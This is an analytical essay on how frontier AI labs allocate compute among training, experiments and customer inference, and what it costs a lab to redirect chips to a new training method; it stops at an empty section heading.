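*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for independent auditors to check labs' reports of how they use their compute. In its sample disclosure, which uses illustrative figures rather than a real lab's data, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to customers and 7% is idle.

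### How large the fleets are

OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Computing capacity grew faster than power, about seventeenfold in two years, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

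To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year resembled the mix that Nvidia was selling. It gave 90% odds that the gigawatts measure the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, and 10% that they also include cooling and the rest of the building, which would mean fewer chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the power-based estimate. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

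The last column of the next table gives each lab's figure divided by the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
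| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The world total is uncertain too, because some of the chips sold are still in storage or awaiting installation. The figure of 16 million is based on a three-month delay between sale and use. If the delay was six months, only about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share was closer to 15%. Epoch AI therefore gives a range of 10–15% for OpenAI.

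SpaceXAI has the narrowest range in the table because its chips are mostly at two sites in Memphis that its parent company has described in public filings. The Anthropic estimate starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. OpenAI is a rival with an interest in the figure. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less calculation per watt than Nvidia's latest chips.

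At Google and Meta, the AI lab's compute is hard to separate from the rest of the company's. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were running, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's research and models used 46% of those. Google has said only that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs DeepMind's models for corporate customers. Meta also uses its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI guesses that the lab gets about half.

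All five figures are for chips available to the lab. Epoch AI didn't estimate how many were busy at any moment.

Labs' computing fleets have grown a great deal since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the new capacity came from SpaceX, which rented the Colossus 1 site to Anthropic and still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own lab in mid-2026.

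The world's supply of AI compute is growing more slowly than the leading labs' spending. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have probably increased their shares of world compute in 2026, but no 2026 estimate covers all five fleets, as the 2025 one does.

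### What keeps the chips busy

Customer demand for model output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the two in tokens per second. For supply, it considers a hypothetical case in which all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute, serve Kimi K2.6, a large, openly available Chinese model.

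Serving a request has two stages. The chips first read the user's text, all of it at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Then they write the answer one token at a time. For each new token they have to fetch the model's weights from memory, and this fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Many users can share one fetch, so a rack of chips produces more when it serves more people at once. For a rack of 72 GB200s, with requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the time in milliseconds to serve *B* users together is about

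*t* = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*).

The first term is the time for arithmetic, and the second is the time for moving data. With 100 users, the rack takes 919 milliseconds to write 100,000 tokens, or about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, it writes about 667,000 per second. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the limit, so adding users doesn't increase the rate. Epoch AI checked its model against 111 test runs and settled on about 400,000 tokens per second as a realistic figure.

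Across all the chips, this comes to 20 billion output tokens per second with short requests, but only 500 million if each request contains 128,000 tokens, as can happen when an AI agent works through a large codebase. A shift from chat to agents can therefore use all the chips' capacity even if the number of output tokens stays the same, because each token can take up to 40 times as much capacity.

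Demand is harder to measure. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, including the text its models read, and one estimate for all providers was about 5 billion. Both had grown about tenfold in a year, while Epoch AI expected inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold. If those rates continued, demand would roughly triple each year relative to supply.

Epoch AI also estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as some staff at Apple and Meta do. Together, these engineers would want 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. For the longest requests, most of that range exceeds what the chips could supply.

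Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in this comparison. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are, and much of the growth may come from small, cheap ones. By Epoch AI's figures, the chips could have handled all current traffic if requests were short or of medium length. Supply may also be growing faster than 3.4-fold. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Even that is less than half the rate at which token use was growing.

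The companies' finances are better evidence of a shortage, because they show what labs will pay for compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the company's filing to sell shares. In that filing, Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to two costs. The larger was $5.0 billion for compute rented under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts.

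That is about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the quarter. Anthropic probably had few idle chips, since it paid a premium for more at short notice and was already limiting its subscribers' use at peak hours. It has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

Research would fill the chips even if customers didn't. Researchers, human or AI, think of ideas and write the code to test them, but the tests need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which

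software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI assistants make a lab's researchers four times as productive and its R&D compute stays the same, progress goes up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1, and so does the value of one more experiment chip. The lab would have to quadruple its R&D compute to bring the value of an extra chip back to its original level. The exponents are rough, but the conclusion depends only on labor and compute each making the other more useful. So as AI takes over more of the research, the queue for experiment compute should get longer.

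### How much larger one run could be

If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, a lab that wants a much larger run has plenty of other work to take chips from. Let *f* be the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs, and *x* the fraction of experiment compute that the lab moves to them. Final runs then grow by a factor of

1 + *x*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

With *f* = 0.1, moving half of the experiments' compute to final runs makes them 5.5 times as large, and moving all of it makes them ten times as large. If inference uses half of the whole fleet, as at OpenAI in 2025, moving that compute too makes final runs 20 times as large. With a new method that has a compute multiplier of 3, the 5.5-fold increase would become 16.5-fold in effective compute. At MiniMax, where *f* is 22.6%, moving half of the experiments' compute makes final runs only 2.7 times as large, so a lab that uses a larger share of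 its compute for experiments can enlarge its final runs more.

These factors are averages over a year, and on a given day there may be much less room to expand a run. OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, so it had perhaps 200,000 in the middle of the year. The GPT-4.5 run accounted for about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending that year, but it probably used a fifth to a half of the fleet while it lasted. Using the whole fleet would have given the run only two to five times as many chips. To use more compute than that, it would have had to last longer.

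Labs' chip fleets may since have grown faster than their largest training runs. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, about 13% of what its AI lab had at the end of 2024 and 3% of what it had a year later. A run on 100,000 H100s would have used about 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. It is unclear whether runs in 2026 are still that small compared with the fleets, because labs now rarely disclose how many chips a run uses.

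The best source of chips for a new method differs from lab to lab. At OpenAI in 2024, experiments used about two thirds of all compute and were easily the largest block that managers could redirect. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute in 2025, experiments fell to 45% of OpenAI's total that year, behind inference at 50%. On the same assumption, Anthropic used 54% of its compute for experiments and 40% for inference in 2025.

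Anthropic probably devotes a larger share of its compute to serving customers now than it did then, though how much larger is hard to say. In 2025 it spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have required $10.2 billion of inference, which is more than its entire compute bill. Inference must therefore cost much less per dollar of revenue than it did in 2025. If the cost has fallen by half, to 30 cents, inference still takes about $5 billion a quarter, or roughly half of the compute bill.

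A lab can't redirect all of the compute that runs its models. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, and these chips may equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimate of OpenAI's compute. Its estimate for Anthropic includes similar capacity at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for those chips, but it may not be able to switch them from serving customers to research.

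## What a lab gives up when it redirects compute

The cost of redirecting compute depends on what work stops, how many chips the lab moves, and how close its current training run is to finishing.

### The value of the last chip

The marginal value of compute in a given use is what the lab would gain by adding one unit or lose by removing one. If the last unit in experiments is worth more than the last unit in inference, the lab gains by moving a unit from inference to experiments. Each move narrows the gap, because researchers try their most promising ideas first and the lab turns away its least valuable requests first. A lab that allocates well keeps moving compute until the last unit is worth the same in every use.

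When such a lab redirects a few units, it loses about the same amount wherever it takes them from. Further units cost more and more. As an illustration, suppose that every doubling of the compute in a use adds the same value, and set the value of the last unit at 1. Taking *f* units from experiments then costs

400 × ln(400 / (400 − *f*)).

A lab that redirects 10 units of compute loses about 10 units of value, or 1.01 per unit. The loss rises to 277 for 200 units, or 1.39 per unit, and to 555 for 300 units, or 1.85 per unit. The lab loses less if it spreads the cut across uses. Taking 89 of the 200 units from experiments and 111 from inference, in proportion to their size, reduces the loss from 277 to 226.

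Company accounts give the average value of compute, which can be far from its marginal value. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of inference, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). But a company that moves a hundredth of its inference chips to research could lose less than a hundredth of its revenue, because it can first cut back on the requests that bring in the least revenue, such as those from heavy users on flat-rate subscriptions.

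In the same six months, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research, four times what it spent on serving customers. Inference cost it 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 60 cents in 2025. At that rate, inference for the third quarter's $17 billion of revenue cost about $2.5 billion, which is closer to a quarter of the compute bill than to half. The published figures don't quite agree, though. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the company's compute costs at $5.6 billion in the second quarter. That would leave $6.5 billion of the six-month total for the first quarter, but spending is unlikely to have fallen. The research figure may include some infrastructure that the quarterly figure leaves out.

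Anthropic was limiting its subscribers' use at peak hours while most of its compute spending went to research. Its managers presumably thought that the last chip they assigned to research was worth at least as much there as it would have been serving customers.

The price a lab pays to rent its newest chips is a better guide to marginal value, since the lab wouldn't pay it without expecting to gain at least as much. Anthropic paid well above its long-term rates in the third quarter, which suggests it valued extra compute highly. For a company that can rent out its own chips, the market rent measures what it gives up by keeping them. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX describes using its compute for its own models, such as Grok 5, or providing it to customers. Either party can end SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX would have to wait that long to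 use those chips for a new method, and would then forgo about $15 billion a year in rent from Anthropic.

### Why real labs don't balance perfectly

No lab can measure all these values in the same unit. Revenue from a customer arrives within weeks, while an experiment may prove useful a year later or never. Managers have to set quotas by guessing, and the quotas can go out of date as projects succeed or fail. A lab that allocates badly has some chips doing work of little value, and it gives up less by redirecting them than the theory suggests. A discoverer who knows which projects have stalled may be able to get a fair amount of compute without displacing much valuable work.

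Redirecting even a little compute can also stop a whole experiment, because one that needs 50 units at once may be impossible with 45. The kind of chip matters too. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, with software that decides which work runs on which. Forlini reports that, according to the company, the software took "years of significant investment" to build. Without something like it, a lab could have too many of one kind of chip and too few of another, with no quick way to correct the imbalance.

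Customers are a special case because they can leave. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut back or stop with little or no notice. If Anthropic took their capacity for three months, it might lose some of their business for years. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Those customers are less likely to leave, but Anthropic presumably has less freedom to cut their capacity.

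### A worked trade-off between training and inference

A lab can often reach a given level of performance either by training a small model for longer than usual, so that it needs less compute to run, or by training less and using more compute on each request. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* examines which combination uses the least total compute.

Suppose a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) to train a model and 100 to run it. If ten times as much training lets it cut inference to a tenth with no loss of quality, it can use 10 on each, and the total falls from 101 to 20. Whenever multiplying training compute by some factor divides inference compute by the same factor, the total is lowest when the two are equal.

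Other exchange rates give other splits. Let an increase of *β* orders of magnitude in training compute save *α* orders of magnitude in inference. At the cheapest point, a small step along this exchange must leave the total unchanged, so *β* times the training compute equals *α* times the inference compute. The share for training is therefore

*α* / (*α* + *β*).

If using ten times as much compute for training cuts inference compute by a factor of 100, then *β* = 1 and *α* = 2, and two thirds of the compute should go to training. Epoch AI checks this with a total of 300 zettaFLOP. If the lab starts with 150 each for training and inference, it can multiply training by 10^0.1 and divide inference by 10^0.2, which lowers the total to 283. If it starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step raises the total to 315.

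A lab that is slightly off the best split needs little extra compute. In the one-for-one case, increasing training from 10 to 12.6 and cutting inference from 10 to 7.9 raises the total by less than 3%. A large imbalance requires much more compute, as the fall in the total from 101 to 20 shows.

The analysis relies on an earlier survey of techniques, which found that each could usually cut either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude while increasing the other by slightly more than one. Epoch AI concluded that labs should spend similar amounts on training and inference, and that neither amount should exceed the other by a factor of ten for long. OpenAI's 2024 spending was within that limit, at about $480 million for final training runs and $1.8 billion for inference. But experiments cost much more than either, and the analysis doesn't include them. It also assumes that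 the lab knows in advance how much customers will use the model, and that it can always trade training compute for inference compute. A lab that has already pushed every inference-saving technique to its limit can't reduce inference compute further by training more.

The same reasoning applies to a new training method. If the lab that uses 10 on training and 10 on inference adopts a method with a compute multiplier of 3 and trains the same model, it uses 3.3 + 10 = 13.3. It can use less in total by training beyond the old level and saving on inference. The lowest total in this illustration is 11.5, with about 5.8 on each. A training method can free more than 40% of the compute that serves customers, but only after the lab has trained the next model and put it into service.

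### When to abandon a run

The chips in the main training run are the most suitable ones for a new training method, since they are already connected and set up for a large job. Taking them means abandoning a run in progress. Suppose the run needs *T* units of compute in total and the lab has completed a fraction *p* of it. Finishing will take (1 − *p*)*T*. If the new method has to start from scratch, reaching the same result will take *T*/*m*. Restarting saves compute only if

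*T*/*m* < (1 − *p*)*T*, or *m* > 1/(1 − *p*).

Restarting also wastes a fixed amount of compute, because the chips sit idle while engineers set up the new run and find its bugs. If this amount is *c* units, the condition becomes *m* > 1/(1 − *p* − *c*/*T*). In the last column of this illustrative table, *c* is a tenth of the full run.

| Share of the run completed | Multiplier needed, no switching cost | Multiplier needed, switching cost of 10% |
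|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 2 | above 2.5 |
| 80% | above 5 | above 10 |
| 90% | above 10 | no multiplier is enough |

If switching to a new method takes up 10% of a 90-day run on 30,000 chips, the chips sit idle for nine days. If the run is already 90% complete, the old method also needs only nine more days, so the lab would finish it by the time a new run could begin.

In a 90-day run, switching to a method with a multiplier of 3 and no switching overhead breaks even on day 60, when the run is two thirds complete. On day 45, the old method needs another 45 days and the new one would need 30. On day 72, the old method needs only 18 more days, so restarting would delay the result by 12 days.

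The new method may also fail at full scale. The lab can save the old run's state, known as a checkpoint, and return to it after a failure, so it risks only the compute it uses before noticing the failure. Let *e* be that amount and *q* the chance of success. In expectation, the risk has the same effect as a switching cost of *e*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With even odds and a trial that uses a tenth of the run's compute, this equals a tenth of the run's compute, so the last column of the table applies again.

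The compute a lab has already used affects these conditions only by reducing how much it still needs. Suppose two labs each need $100 million of compute to finish a run. One has spent $200 million, and the other has spent $400 million because a fault forced it to repeat half the work. If a new method would reach the same result for $80 million, both should switch, because neither can recover its past spending by carrying on.

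A lab owes some bills whichever job runs on its chips, so they aren't a cost of redirecting compute. Anthropic, for example, has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and Kahn reports that it will owe much of this regardless of how much it uses. These commitments do make revenue from customers harder to give up, since Anthropic needs that revenue to pay for them.

#### Keeping the old model or its checkpoint

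So far, the new run has only had to match the old one. A lab with a better method will more likely want a better model, and may want the old one too. Suppose each run takes the cluster 90 days, and the new method gives the new model three times the effective compute of the old one. On day 72, the lab can finish the old model on day 90 and the new one on day 180, or it can drop the old model and have the new one on day 162. Switching brings the better model forward by 18 days, but leaves the lab with neither model for the 72 days after day 90. Few companies would accept that if customers were waiting or a competitor was about to release something. Switching on day 9 looks much more attractive, because it brings the better model forward by 81 days and leaves the lab with neither model for only nine days.

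The choice is easier if the new method can continue from the old checkpoint. Let *k* be the fraction of the completed work that carries over. The new method then needs (1 − *kp*)*T*/*m*, and switching saves compute if

*m* > (1 − *kp*)/(1 − *p*).

When a run is 80% complete, a new method must use compute 5 times as efficiently as the old one to break even if none of the completed work carries over, 3 times as efficiently if half does, and just as efficiently if all of it does. In the last case, any improvement justifies switching, leaving aside the cost of the switch itself.

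How often that happens depends on the kind of discovery. A new architecture usually makes the old weights useless or nearly useless, but a lab can feed better training data to the existing model for the rest of the run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of data collections and model recipes from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given test performance by a factor of 12, and better models and training procedures cut it by a factor of 3.7. If this held for large runs, most of the gains came from improvements that might not have required a restart. But their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than a plausible figure for GPT-4o, and their tests were fairly easy.

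Methods for the later stages of training interfere even less with the main run. Labs first pretrain a base model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning and other techniques to turn it into a useful product. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen data, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's base models had similar losses from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came after pretraining.

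Equal losses don't prove that OpenAI reused the same base model, and the company measured them on a small amount of text. Still, these comparisons suggest that a discovery can bring a large gain without a new base model. A lab that makes such a discovery can take chips from experiments instead of its main run.

### Busy chips and idle chips

Return to the lab with 1,000 units. If its largest run uses *r* units, and it switches that run to a method with multiplier *m* and adds *f* units from any source, the run's effective compute rises by a factor of

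*m*(*r* + *f*)/*r*.

With *r* = 100 and *m* = 3, this illustrative lab has the following choices.

| Units added to the run | Rise in the run's effective compute | Work that stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold | none outside the main run |
| 100 | 6-fold | a quarter of the experiments |
| 200 | 9-fold | half of the experiments |
| 400 | 15-fold | all experiments |
| 900 | 30-fold | all experiments and all service to customers |

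A lab with 200 idle units would get the same ninefold rise, since the formula doesn't depend on what the added chips were doing before. If the chips were busy, the lab would have to give up half its experiments, or 277 in the earlier illustration. The threefold rise in the top row requires no extra chips, so a shortage of compute can't prevent it. The lab only needs its main run to be at a point where switching makes sense.

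The ninefold rise combines a factor of 3 from the method with a factor of 3 from the extra chips. The lab could have had the second factor earlier by taking the same 200 units from experiments. If it was allocating compute well, it had decided that the gain wasn't worth the lost experiments. That leaves open why a better method would change the decision.

A new method might not lead a lab to move compute between projects. Suppose every doubling of effective compute adds the same value. A method that triples a run's effective compute then adds a fixed amount of value, however many chips the run has. Another chip still increases the run's effective compute by the same percentage, so it is worth the same as before. The lab therefore switches its main run to the new method and leaves the rest of its compute where it is.

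Larger runs may bring better returns than that. If value grows with the square root of effective compute, a multiplier of 3 makes each chip in the run √3, or about 1.7, times as valuable. The lab should then move chips into the run until an additional chip would again add the same value in every use. Under the earlier assumptions for experiments and inference, this happens after about 123 units have moved, so the run grows from 100 units to 223 and its effective compute rises 6.7-fold. If the lab had 200 idle units, it would add them all to the run under either assumption about returns, as long as each added more value than its electricity cost. Having no idle chips therefore limits how much the lab expands the run, but by how much depends on how quickly the returns to a larger run diminish, which nobody outside the labs knows well.

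Taking compute from experiments for a short time may do little harm. In Tadepalli's model, software progress grows with compute to the power of 0.45, so halving the compute for experiments slows progress by 27%. If a lab's methods normally improve threefold a year, three months at the slower rate would leave them about 7% less efficient than otherwise. In exchange, the lab gets a main run three times as large. On these numbers, the trade looks good enough to make for every big run, and labs do make it to some extent, as GPT-4.5's large share of OpenAI's fleet suggests. However, the model treats all experiments alike, but the lab can't safely interrupt those that prepare for the large run itself. A permanent cut would do much more harm because the loss would compound each year.

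### When a later start overtakes a long run

A lab also has to consider what it would gain by waiting. A run that starts today uses today's methods until it ends, so if methods and chips keep improving, a competitor that starts later may finish first. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this reasoning to work out how long a run can sensibly last.

They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting later means better hardware but less time to use it. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run that starts at time *s* and ends at the deadline *D* gets a total proportional to

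e^(*gs*) × (*D* − *s*).

A short delay raises the first factor by a proportion *g* per year of delay and lowers the second by 1/(*D* − *s*). The two effects cancel when *D* − *s* = 1/*g*, so the best length for a run is

*L* = 1/*g*.

With *g* = 0.82, for example, postponing the start of a two-year run by a month shortens it by 4.2% but makes the remaining time 6.9% more productive, so the lab should wait. The same delay shortens a one-year run by 8.3% for the same gain, so the lab should start that run now. The break-even length is about 1.2 years.

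The answer depends heavily on which improvements the developer can get only by waiting. The original growth rates were 0.28 for hardware, 0.54 for algorithms and 1.03 for budgets.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
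| The same, but the developer can add new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues added the last row in May 2026. Its figure is longer because a developer that can add new chips during a run doesn't need to wait for its budget to grow before starting. The developer still has a reason to wait for better algorithms, since it may have to choose the training method at the start.

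Algorithms have improved faster than the 2022 analysis assumed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the gain, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. In a 2025 update, Epoch AI used annual gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware, and estimated that the longest sensible training run was 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It left out budgets because developers can now add chips during a run, with some engineering effort. Frontier runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and were on course to reach the limit around May 2027, give or take about two years.

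Progress may have sped up since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study of 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation group METR, found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding four years. Loss also falls when a lab uses more compute, so this isn't a sevenfold acceleration in algorithms. But if algorithms came to improve 27-fold a year, for example, which is three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale, the longest sensible run would shrink to 3.3 months.

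In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks a less dramatic explanation should be the default. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, on compute it had not yet used for pretraining. If so, part of the acceleration is a single catch-up, and projecting it forward would underestimate the longest sensible run. gw also says that outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, well under the 8.6-month limit.

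The argument gives an upper limit on the length of a training run but doesn't predict how long a typical run will be. New chips arrive in generations a year or two apart, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that a lab renting a small part of the available chips has an incentive instead to wait and then train briefly on many more of them. They defend the fixed deadline by pointing to competition. When many labs start at different times, the largest model released in any quarter will come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length. They also expect uncertainty to favor shorter runs, because a developer who can't foresee the next improvement won't want to commit its compute for long.

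The condition for abandoning a run leads to the same limit. Suppose algorithms improve steadily at a rate *g* and the lab keeps the same chips. At time *t*, a run of length *L* is a fraction *t*/*L* complete, and the best new method has a multiplier of e^(*gt*). If *L* is at most 1/*g*, this multiplier never reaches the 1/(1 − *t*/*L*) needed to justify a restart. If *L* is longer, a restart is justified soon after the run begins. With algorithms improving threefold a year, 1/*g* is 10.9 months. Three months into an 18-month run, the multiplier is 1.32 and a restart requires only 1.2, so a new run would finish first.

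Halfway through a 90-day run, the trend would give a multiplier of only 1.15, or 1.5 if algorithms were improving 27-fold a year. A restart requires a multiplier of 2, so steady progress never justifies one in runs of this length. A lab should abandon such a run only for a discovery far above the trend, preferably one that arrives early.

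## What slows the transfer of compute inside a lab

Even when a new method is worth more than the work it would displace, the lab can't move chips to it immediately. The researcher first has to get test jobs through the queue, then persuade the managers who control larger blocks of chips. After that, engineers have to make the method run on whatever hardware becomes available, and the lab may have promised some of that hardware to customers. Some of these steps take minutes, while others can take years.

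### Waiting in the queue

The first tests of a new method usually need few chips, so the researcher can run them within the team's quota. The wait to start them depends mostly on how busy the cluster is.

In the simplest model of a queue, one machine runs one job at a time, in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random, and their lengths vary at random around an average *S*. The utilization *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. If job lengths follow an exponential distribution, the job in progress always has an average of *S* left to run, however long it has been going. A new job's mean wait *W* is therefore *S* times the average number of jobs already there. That number equals the arrival rate times the average time a job spends waiting and running, *W* + *S*. Since the arrival rate times *S* is *u*,

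*W* = *u*(*W* + *S*), which gives *W* = *S* × *u*/(1 − *u*).

The mean wait is 9 job lengths at 90% utilization and 19 at 95%. A lab that raises utilization from 90% to 95% gets about 6% more work out of its machine but roughly doubles the mean wait.

The formula applies to a job that needs the whole cluster. Small jobs wait much less, because on a cluster running 100 jobs at once, one of them is nearly always about to finish.

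| Utilization | Mean wait, one job at a time | Mean wait, 100 jobs at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 job lengths | under 0.01 job lengths |
| 90% | 9 | about 0.02 |
| 95% | 19 | about 0.1 |
| 99% | 99 | about 0.9 |

If jobs last a day on average and the cluster is 95% busy, a small test starts after two or three hours, while a job that needs every chip waits nearly three weeks. The wait for most large tests is between these two. Waits in real queues are shorter than they would be if jobs arrived at random, because researchers submit fewer jobs when they see a long queue.

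Managers can shorten a project's wait by giving it priority, but this delays other teams. Suppose the one-machine cluster is 90% busy and a new project's jobs take up another 5% of its capacity. If everyone queues in order, the mean wait goes from 9 job lengths to 19. If the new project's jobs always go next, they wait one job length on average, and everyone else's mean wait goes from 9 to 20. On the Meta clusters described earlier, a high-priority job can also displace a job that has been running for two hours, so a favored project should rarely wait much longer than that.

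### Budgets set in advance

A method that works on 50 chips may next need a test on 5,000, which is more than most teams' quotas allow. According to a commenter on the newsletter ChinaTalk, each research team has a compute budget set in advance and queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it, so an additional researcher speeds up progress only if their ideas are better than the average idea already in the queue. The commenter was responding to an interview with the compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim, who had said that research and serving customers compete for chips inside the leading AI companies, and had wondered whether labs run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. The commenter replied that compute doesn't move so freely between research and inference.

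The commenter cites no evidence, but the description fits what Meta's engineers have published about quotas and full queues. The conclusion about new researchers is too strong. If a team drops its least promising experiment to make room, a new idea only has to be more promising than that one, and a method that cuts compute to a third should easily qualify. Fixed budgets also don't rule out what Heim had in mind, because a budget can set how much compute a team gets in a month without setting the hours when the team gets it.

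Nobody outside the labs knows how long a typical compute allocation lasts. If managers review allocations every month, a team that makes a discovery waits about two weeks on average for the next review, or about six weeks if reviews are quarterly. A team with a striking result can ask for an exception, but someone senior has to grant it.

### Persuading the people who decide

Even a senior researcher can lose compute to another project. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a longtime employee who had left to start a company, and he became a co-lead of its Gemini models. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute allocation in favor of another project. He left for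 OpenAI shortly afterwards.

The Journal reports that the cut came just before Shazeer left, implying but not stating that it caused his departure. In a public statement from June, quoted by Moyo (2026) in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer called the decision difficult and praised both companies but did not mention compute. Whatever his reason for leaving, the episode shows that Google's managers could take compute from a project backed by one of the company's most prominent researchers and give it to another project.

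One person can sometimes transfer compute without a review. According to *硅谷AI现状*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, people inside Google disagree widely over how to allocate resources, and its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move compute to projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, had long complained that projects there had too little compute. Someone who discovers a new method and has access to a person like Brin might wait days for a decision that takes others a quarter.

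OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get the compute it had been publicly promised. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never kept the promise and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though the team's total allocation never came close to 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

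Part of the trouble was that the promise could mean several things. If OpenAI spread the compute evenly over the four years, the team would get 5% of the July 2023 amount each year. And because the promise covered only compute secured by then, it would shrink quickly as a share of the company's fleet. A fifth of everything OpenAI was running at the end of 2023 comes to about 21,000 H100-equivalents, or little more than 1% of what it had two years later. (Compute "secured" in July 2023 may also have included chips on order, which would make the promise larger.)

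Someone with a better training method will probably get compute sooner than a safety team, because managers under pressure to release products can easily see what they would gain from a method that makes the next model three times as efficient. But they have to believe the claim first. Many methods that look good in small tests fail in larger ones, and a manager who has seen this happen will want an intermediate test before stopping anyone else's work. That test also needs compute and has to wait in the same queue.

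### Making the method run on the available chips

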